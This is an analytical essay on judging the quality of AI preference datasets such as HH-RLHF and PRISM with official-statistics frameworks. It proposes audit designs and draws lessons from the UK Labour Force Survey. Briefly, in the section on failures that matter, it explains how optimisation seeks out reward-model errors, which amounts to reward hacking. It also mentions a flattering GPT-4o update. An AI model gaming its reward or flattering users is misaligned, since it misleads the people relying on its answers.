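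Singpurwalla (2023) presents a scorecard for US agencies in *Describing and Disseminating the FCSM Data Quality Framework* and argues that scores can help users choose between data sources and give producers a benchmark. He adds that a score applies only to a particular use, and that several people with different expertise should work on it together. In *Evaluating data quality for blended data using a data quality framework*, Parker, Mirel and colleagues (2024) rated three kinds of health data "high" or "low" on the dimensions of the US framework. They found the work more complex than they had expected and the ratings subjective, but thought a quantitative tool might help to explain the results.

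A developer with 40 datasets might want a total score for each to decide which to fix first. For a single dataset, the separate indicators are more informative, because in a total score easy public access could offset missing information about the annotators.

### A quality report for HH-RLHF

A dataset's quality depends on its use, so the report below assumes a developer wants to train a helpful and harmless chat assistant on the public version of HH-RLHF.

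| Dimension | Indicator | Value | Source, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Acceptable replies among those preferred as more harmless | 11.8% | Audit by Chehbouni and colleagues |
| Accuracy: who is represented | Coverage error | Cannot be computed | A stated target population and annotators' characteristics |
| Accuracy: measurement | Agreement between annotators | Cannot be computed | Several people's labels for the same comparison |
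| Coherence | Training records found to be flawed after comparison with similar ones | 2.4% | Song and colleagues, with a model as judge |
| Timeliness | Time from labelling to release | Cannot be computed | Dates of the labels |
| Accessibility | Facts about the annotator in each record | None, though anyone can download the file | The public file |
| Revision | Share of labels changed since release | Not known | Papers give three different totals under the same name |

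A real quality report would also have to explain the limits of the two percentages.

Anthropic could perhaps fill in the timeliness row from its own records. Anyone could estimate agreement by paying new annotators to label 1,000 of the public comparisons, which would cost $1,300 at the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. If the new annotators agreed with the old labels 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers did, the margin of error would be about 3 points. The result would be more informative than an empty row, though some of the disagreement might come from changes in taste since 2022.

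The same report for PRISM would differ most in the rows on representation, measurement and timeliness. PRISM includes survey answers from every participant, so a user who chose US adults as the target population could compare the American participants with census figures and reweight their ratings.

PRISM also identifies which ratings came from the same person, so users can estimate how correlated those ratings are, whereas they have to guess for HH-RLHF. PRISM's 1,500 participants gave 68,371 ratings, or about 46 each. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.02, the design effect would be 1.9, and the ratings would be as informative as about 36,000 independent ones. With the same correlation, the labels from HH-RLHF's main annotators would be as informative as at most 1,400 independent ones.

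Agreement between annotators would still be hard to compute for PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely rated the same reply. For timeliness, PRISM names the model behind each reply, so users can at least see how old the models are.

### A minimum audit for 50,000 comparisons

It is much easier to plan an audit before collection starts. Suppose a developer orders 50,000 new comparisons from 50 annotators, in ten batches of 5,000. A small but useful audit would have three parts:

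- Three people, instead of one, label a random 5% of the comparisons.
- The original annotator labels a random 2% again in a later session.
- Every batch contains the same 200 anchor items, for which five people have set a reference label in advance.

| Part of the audit | Extra labels | Share of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Second and third labels for 2,500 comparisons | 5,000 | 10% |
| Repeats of 1,000 comparisons | 1,000 | 2% |
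| 200 anchors in each of ten batches | 2,000 | 4% |
| Five reference labels for each anchor | 1,000 | 2% |
| Total | 9,000 | 18% |

At $10 per label, the collection would cost $500,000, about the size of a small contract in Lambert's account. The audit would add $90,000, plus the time needed to analyse the results, but the second and third labels can also go into the training data. If the developer could afford only 50,000 labels in total, it could collect and audit about 42,000 comparisons. Standard errors would then be about 9% larger than with 50,000 comparisons.

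The comparisons with three labels measure agreement between annotators. If agreement is 73%, the margin of error is about 1.3 points for the whole collection and about 4 points for each of ten equally common topics, so the developer could find topics on which people disagree unusually often. Each annotator would give about 150 of these labels, enough to identify someone who clicks at random, since that person would agree with the others only half the time.

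A tighter budget could reduce the share with three labels from 5% to 2%. The audit would then add 12% instead of 18%. The margin of error would still be only 2 points for overall agreement, but over 6 points for each topic.

The repeats show how often annotators agree with themselves. If they agree with themselves 73% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, inconsistency within each person can explain all the disagreement, and collecting more labels for each comparison would help find the typical choice. If they agree with themselves 90% of the time but still agree with each other 73% of the time, they must differ in stable ways, which a majority vote would hide. With 1,000 repeats, a gap of more than about 3 points between the two rates is unlikely to be chance. The repeats have to come late enough that annotators don't remember their first answer.

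The developer could also use the repeats to test whether the position of an answer matters, by swapping the two answers in half of them at no extra cost. If people changed their preferred answer much more often in the swapped repeats than in the others, some of them were probably favouring one side of the screen.

The anchors can reveal drift. With 200 anchors per batch, agreement with the reference labels has to change by about 9 points between two batches to reach the usual threshold for significance. A slow, steady change is easier to detect, because the developer can fit a line through all ten batches. A total change of about 6 points would then be enough. Annotators needn't see the same anchor twice, because each of the 50 people could label four anchors per batch, or 40 of the 200 over the whole job.

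The developer should hide which items belong to the audit. It should also store metadata with every label, especially an annotator number, because nobody could analyse the repeats without one.

None of the three parts would show whether the vendor's annotators differ from the people who will use the model, or whether nearly all the annotators misread the question in the same way. The developer would have to compare the annotators with its target population to find the first problem, and hold a few cognitive interviews to find the second. Someone outside the collection team should do the analysis.

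### When one dimension costs another

More checking takes more time, so the data are older when they are released. One of the datasets that Parker and colleagues examined combined a national health survey with records of housing assistance. They rated it high on accuracy but low on timeliness, because processing the survey, arranging data sharing and linking the records took so long. The survey data ended in 2018, so researchers couldn't use the dataset to study COVID-19.

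A developer that replaces its chat model every four weeks would have a similar problem. If annotators need two weeks to compare the current model's answers and the audit takes another two, the labels will be ready just as a new model replaces the one they describe. The developer could instead check the anchors as soon as each batch arrives, start training, and finish the audit later. Statistical offices likewise publish preliminary estimates, which the Spotlight indicators allow if the producer considers their accuracy before publication and informs users about their quality. But a fault discovered in the fourth week may already have affected a model.

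Publishing only some of an evaluation dataset's questions allows outside checks while limiting the risk of leaks. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the publisher releases a random 200. If outside experts find ten wrong answers among them, about 5% of the whole test is probably wrong, with a margin of error of 3 points. The other 800 questions stay secret, so outsiders can't identify the 40 or so wrong answers they probably contain. Comparing a model's scores on the public and secret questions also helps to detect leaks. If a model scores around 70%, a lead of more than about 7 points on the public questions would suggest that it had been exposed to them before.

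Uniform instructions can raise agreement by removing real differences of opinion. In the earlier example of the panicking presenter, 73% of annotators preferred the sympathetic answer, so two chosen at random would agree 61% of the time. If the developer told everyone to choose the more sympathetic answer and 97% complied, agreement would rise to 94%. A quality report with only the agreement rate would make this look like a large improvement, but the dataset would no longer show that 27% of people preferred the blunt answer. The developer could give strict instructions on factual errors, leave questions of style open, and report agreement separately for each, so that the vendor has no reason to train annotators to agree on style.

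## Should AI developers adopt the standard?

No AI developer appears to have published a quality report on its preference data using the headings that statistical offices use in theirs. Researchers have combined ideas from official statistics and machine learning for several years, but mostly to help statistical offices judge the machine learning they use to produce statistics. Far fewer have examined the data developers use to build models.

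### Earlier work between the two fields

Wesley Yung and colleagues published the main framework for statistical offices, the Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms, in 2022. *Responsible AI and Algorithmic Adoption in Methodology Development for National Statistical Offices* (2026) lists the framework's five dimensions as accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness. An office that trains a program to turn job descriptions into occupation codes would check how often the codes are right, whether anyone can explain them, whether a second run gives the same codes, and how much time and money the program saves.

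*On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* (Dumpert, 2025) reports that an expanded version of the standard, which adds robustness and punctuality, is now binding on German official statistics. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, want fairness to be a separate dimension. Dumpert thinks the existing quality rules already cover the risk of bias, because they require offices to represent every relevant subgroup correctly. A separate check seems safer for preference data, because when Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 white Americans choose one model for everyone, the average result improved slightly but non-white participants were worse off.

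Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argued in 2024 that collecting labels for training data is much like running a survey. They focus on getting accurate answers, recruiting varied annotators and documenting the process. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts the total survey error framework to tests in which models act as judges.

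Some checklists for other kinds of AI data come close to covering all the headings. *SciHorizon* (2025) rates scientific datasets on completeness, accuracy, consistency and timeliness. The checklist in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) includes measures of uncertainty and published quality procedures, and *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets* (2026) covers annotation quality and versioning. However, labels in these fields usually have a right answer, which preferences often lack. Nobody seems to have assessed a preference dataset under all the headings.

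### The argument for adopting it

The case for adoption rests on four premises:

1. Preference labels are measurements taken from people.
2. Their errors are of kinds that official statistics already measures.
3. The quality dimensions cover the failures that matter in training.
4. Checking costs less than the harm it prevents.

The first two hold up fairly well. The third is false as it stands, and the fourth depends on the kind of error.

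### Are the labels measurements taken from people?

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter acknowledge that labelling differs from answering a survey. Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves and finish when the questions run out, whereas annotators mostly judge something outside themselves, repeat the same task many times, and often choose when to stop.

Both activities still involve the same four mental steps. In the example of the panicking presenter, an annotator has to understand what "better" means (comprehension), recall what helps nervous people (retrieval), use that to compare the two answers (integration), and choose the option on the form that matches their judgment (mapping). If the form doesn't allow ties, an annotator who finds the answers equally good can't record that view, however carefully they took the first three steps.

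The premise is untrue of labels that come from models, which supplied 68% of the pairs in the RLHFlow mix. But researchers have also adapted total survey error to models that stand in for people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one adaptation, which traces each error to a stage in the design of the simulation. In a test it reports, Kumagae and Kaneko had six language models imitate respondents to two US social surveys, and then measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. Under the main settings, all six did worse than a baseline that drew each answer independently from the overall distribution of human answers. A developer who replaces annotators with a model may therefore still have a coverage problem, and can test for it.

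### Are the errors familiar?

Survey respondents often take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. They skip the instructions, pick the first acceptable option, or give the same answer to every question in a grid. Annotators probably do similar things. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive if they appeared later. The experiment's design couldn't show whether tiredness was the cause.

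Not every concern about surveys applies to annotation. Survey researchers have long debated whether a "don't know" option lets people avoid thinking. In one experiment, half the annotators had that option, but fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. Developers should therefore treat survey research as a good source of hypotheses to test on their own annotation forms.

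*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists common errors in preference data. Annotators mistake length for helpfulness and fluency for correctness, which are measurement errors. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, which raises a question of validity. The textbook also lists distribution shift, where training leads the model to write unusual answers. Unemployment surveys have no close counterpart to this, because a statistical office doesn't change the labour market to raise its own estimate.

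Preference data also serve a different purpose from surveys, which estimate a value for a population. Developers use preference data to teach a model patterns that it applies to conversations nobody has labelled. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) explains a similar difference with an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A machine makes bolts, which its owner packs in boxes of 100. The owner might ask how many bolts in one box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. If an inspector checks every bolt in a box and finds three bad ones, the owner knows the exact number for that box but not the machine's average, because a machine with a defect rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5% could plausibly have produced that box.

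Official statistics traditionally describe an existing population, but a developer needs to know how a system will behave on new cases. Correcting every label in a dataset wouldn't show how the reward model will score future conversations.

Survey methods still apply, because a reward model estimates what share of people would prefer one answer to another. That share is a population value, although each pair of answers has its own. Puts and colleagues propose a "total machine learning error" model, building on earlier work that treats the training set as a sample, the labels as imperfect measurements and the trained parameters as estimates. They concede that translating survey errors into machine learning is difficult. They also assume that one true function links the inputs to the outcome. People who sincerely disagree about answers don't share such a function, so a developer must first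 decide whose preferences to estimate.

### Do the dimensions cover the failures that matter?

Statistical offices mostly publish totals and averages, in which a few bad records do little harm. Policy optimisation can seek out exactly those records' effects. Take a reward model that scores one answer in 1,000 ten points too high and every other answer correctly. Its average error is 0.01 points, so a test on randomly chosen answers would make it look excellent. But if the language model writes many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the overrated ones will usually win:

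chance that at least one candidate is overrated = 1 − 0.999^n

The chance is 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning doesn't pick from a list, but it has a similar effect.

None of the five output principles in the European Code would reveal this fault. Robustness, in the German version of the algorithms framework, comes closer, but it concerns whether a model still works when the population changes, not whether it withstands a search for its mistakes.

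Statistical offices handle unequal risks through selective editing, which concentrates checks on the records that could most change the published figure, such as the returns of very large firms. A developer could do the same after each round of training by having people compare the model's highest-scoring answers with some of its middling ones. If people don't prefer the high-scoring answers, their scores probably reflect a fault in the reward model that optimisation has exposed. Such a check might have caught the problem with version 12 of Meta's chat model, which scored well while engagement fell. The third premise therefore needs an extra dimension for how well the labels hold up under optimisation, which a developer can measure only with a trained model.

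### Is the checking worth its cost?

Many machine learning researchers would skip the audit and judge the data by the resulting model. Schenk and Kern describe this approach, in which researchers train several models on one part of the data, test them on a part they held back, and choose the one that predicts best. It appeals to developers because they want good data only as a means to a good model.

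But a test on held-back labels can't reveal a bias that the training labels share. If annotators skim and pick the longer answer, a reward model that has learned to favour length will also predict their held-back choices well. Splitting the data guards only against memorising the training labels. The user clicks behind OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

Using a model as the judge in a test adds error. Messing studied 141 answers from four models to prompts from a safety benchmark, AILuminate, with three models as judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between judges on particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Standard errors that ignored such choices were 53–70% too small in this study and another on political ideology, so a margin of error reported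 as 1 point should have been 2 or 3. Some of this error cancels out when the same judge compares two models, because a strict judge is strict with both, but it doesn't cancel out in a single safety score.

Large models tolerate random errors in training fairly well. Repairing 2.4% of HH-RLHF, for example, raised accuracy by only half a point, so the case for paying to remove scattered errors from a large training set is weak. That argument does not extend to systematic errors, such as bias among raters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the bias of human feedback raters was the kind that made him most nervous, a remark that Eckman, Kern and colleagues quote in *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*.

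Rankings are also more sensitive to data errors than training is. Messing cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that dropping 0.003% of the votes on Arena changed which model came first. They chose the most influential votes to drop, so random errors at that rate would rarely change the leader. Still, a lead that depends on so few votes is poor evidence that one model is better.

The cheapest checks seem to bring most of the benefit. In the safety study, Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, would cut it by only another 5%. Developers can also have people check the labels most likely to be wrong. For *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), researchers at Apple trained a program to predict which search-result labels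 were wrong. Given one wrong label and one right one, it ranked the wrong label as riskier 65–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The sample audit of 50,000 comparisons added 18% to the cost of the labels. Leaving aside any harm to users, the audit would pay for itself if it had a better than 18% chance of saving the developer from collecting the data again. Nobody has published an estimate of that chance, so the fourth premise remains unproven. The premise is most plausible for inexpensive steps like those Eckman (2025) recommends, such as testing the form and writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level, and least plausible for a full quality report on every small dataset a developer tries out.

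### Independence

A developer could adopt every output principle and still lack what makes a statistical office credible. Eleven of the European Code's 16 principles concern the institution and its processes, and much of the institutional part depends on law. Dumpert explains that German offices may collect almost no official statistics unless parliament has passed a law for them, and that the law outranks the offices' own quality rules. A company, by contrast, can drop a quality standard the year after announcing it.

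The same company usually writes the annotators' instructions, trains the model, chooses the tests and announces the scores. Each step gives it a chance to favour itself, even if no one is dishonest. If a new dataset produces a disappointing score, staff will look hard for errors in the labels, but they may not look as hard when the score is good. Access is also unequal, because the company sees the data long before anyone else, and outsiders may never see them.

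Legal protection has limits, as the US president showed when he dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over routine revisions. Companies can also imitate some of that protection. A developer could give the audit to a team that doesn't report to the head of training, choose the tests in advance, and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. Outsiders would still have to trust that it had done so.

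An outside auditor would help, provided the developer couldn't choose a lenient one or withhold the annotators' identifiers. A possible model is the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, which can publicly withdraw a statistic's accreditation. The regulator's *Suspension and cancellation of accreditation* gives examples. In 2024 the office cancelled the accreditation of census figures on gender identity in England and Wales because of uncertainty about how people had answered the question. In February 2026 it suspended the accreditation of Scotland's breast cancer screening statistics over faults that affected every edition since 2015/16. An equivalent body for AI could accredit a particular version of a dataset for a particular use, though the Scottish case suggests that faults might go unnoticed for years.

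### The UK Labour Force Survey since 2023

The UK Labour Force Survey failed even though its methods were published and it had a code of practice and a regulator. It is the main source of Britain's employment and unemployment figures, and its response rate had been falling for years. The regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, raised this in 2020, according to its report *Quality under challenge*. In July 2023 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended a sample boost that had kept the survey going through the pandemic, and between July and September only 12.7% of households responded.

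That October an ONS official warned in an internal email that the sample for one industry had "collapsed to only five individuals" (City AM's *ONS reliability questioned after survey ‘collapsed’ to five respondents*). Shortly afterwards the ONS withdrew its main labour market estimates at a day's notice. The regulator removed the estimates' accreditation in November.

The framework made the failure only partly visible. Anyone could see the response rate falling, but people who don't follow response rates rely on accreditation, and the figures kept theirs for three years after the regulator's warning. They lost it only after the ONS had stopped publishing them. The Financial Times had to use a freedom of information request to get the email about the five respondents.

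The ONS also couldn't tell from the response rate how wrong its estimates were. To find out, it linked survey answers to an independent source, payroll tax records, and published the first results in September 2026. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports that weighting the survey to match payroll data would raise the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points. The error also seems to have changed direction, with too many employees in the survey at the height of the pandemic and too few before and after it, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Investigating non-response to the Labour Force Survey using administrative data*. The ONS calls this work experimental and hasn't revised the official figures.

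Agreement between annotators, like a survey's response rate, is easy to publish but only loosely related to bias. Developers need a check comparable to payroll records, such as evidence of whether users who followed an answer solved their problem.

The survey has since recovered much of its sample, with response levels close to pre-pandemic ones by late 2025. In May and June 2026 an operational error left it short of telephone interviewers, and it lost about 1,200 interviews, or 19% of those in the later waves. This time the ONS warned users before it published the affected figures. In August it told the regulator that it would not seek reaccreditation for the old survey's results and would concentrate on a replacement (McKeown and Woolford (2026), in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*). The regulator then changed the results' status from suspended to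 cancelled. The replacement has been delayed from November 2026 to 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford* (2026).

Users still can't be sure what the figures mean. Curtis (2026), a member of parliament, points out in *We don't know how many people are unemployed* that the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6% in November 2026, while payroll data for the same three months showed 32,000 fewer employees.

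In September a parliamentary committee blamed a toxic culture among senior staff at the ONS. It also criticised the board of the UK Statistics Authority and the Cabinet Office for failing to act (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures*, 2026). The Authority, which has accepted the findings, is the parent body of both the ONS and the regulator, so the regulator was less independent of the ONS than its role suggests.

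The number of suspended or cancelled accreditations in the UK rose from 4 in 2023/24 to 16 the next year and 23 the year after. Fourteen of the 16 stemmed from the Labour Force Survey or a related survey. One faulty source can similarly spoil many derived preference datasets. The Office for Statistics Regulation calls the increase "in some ways an indication of the health" of the system. The regulator has an interest in that view, but it is partly right, because the faults would have existed without the suspensions and cancellations, and fewer users would have known about them. An AI company that publishes no quality indicators has nothing comparable to suspend or cancel when its data are faulty.

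### ISO/IEC 5259 and the EU AI Act

Developers who want a data quality standard written for machine learning could use ISO/IEC 5259 instead. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published its five main parts in 2024 and 2025. These parts cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements, a process framework and governance. The measures include some properties that statistical offices don't usually treat as separate dimensions, such as the balance between categories in a dataset. The process framework covers labelling, so a developer could write the framework into a vendor's contract.

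The series fits a company's internal management better than the European Code, which assumes a public body. Outsiders get less from it, because an organisation can choose the measures and targets that suit its purpose and needn't publish the results.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for bias and state their assumptions about what the data measure. Many collectors of "helpfulness" labels have never stated theirs. But Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general chat assistant doesn't automatically count as one. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed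 postponing it to as late as December 2027, partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready.

| | European Code | ISO/IEC 5259 | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Official statistics | Data for analytics and machine learning | High-risk AI systems |
| Force | Self-regulation with peer review | Voluntary | Law |
| Public quality information | Expected | Not required | Not required by the article |

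A developer could reasonably take its measures from ISO/IEC 5259 and its publication and revision practices from the statistical offices. It would still have to decide what counts as an error. Article 10's requirement that data be free of errors makes sense for a misread X-ray, but when two careful annotators prefer different answers to the panicking presenter, neither label is an error until the developer specifies whose preferences the data should represent.
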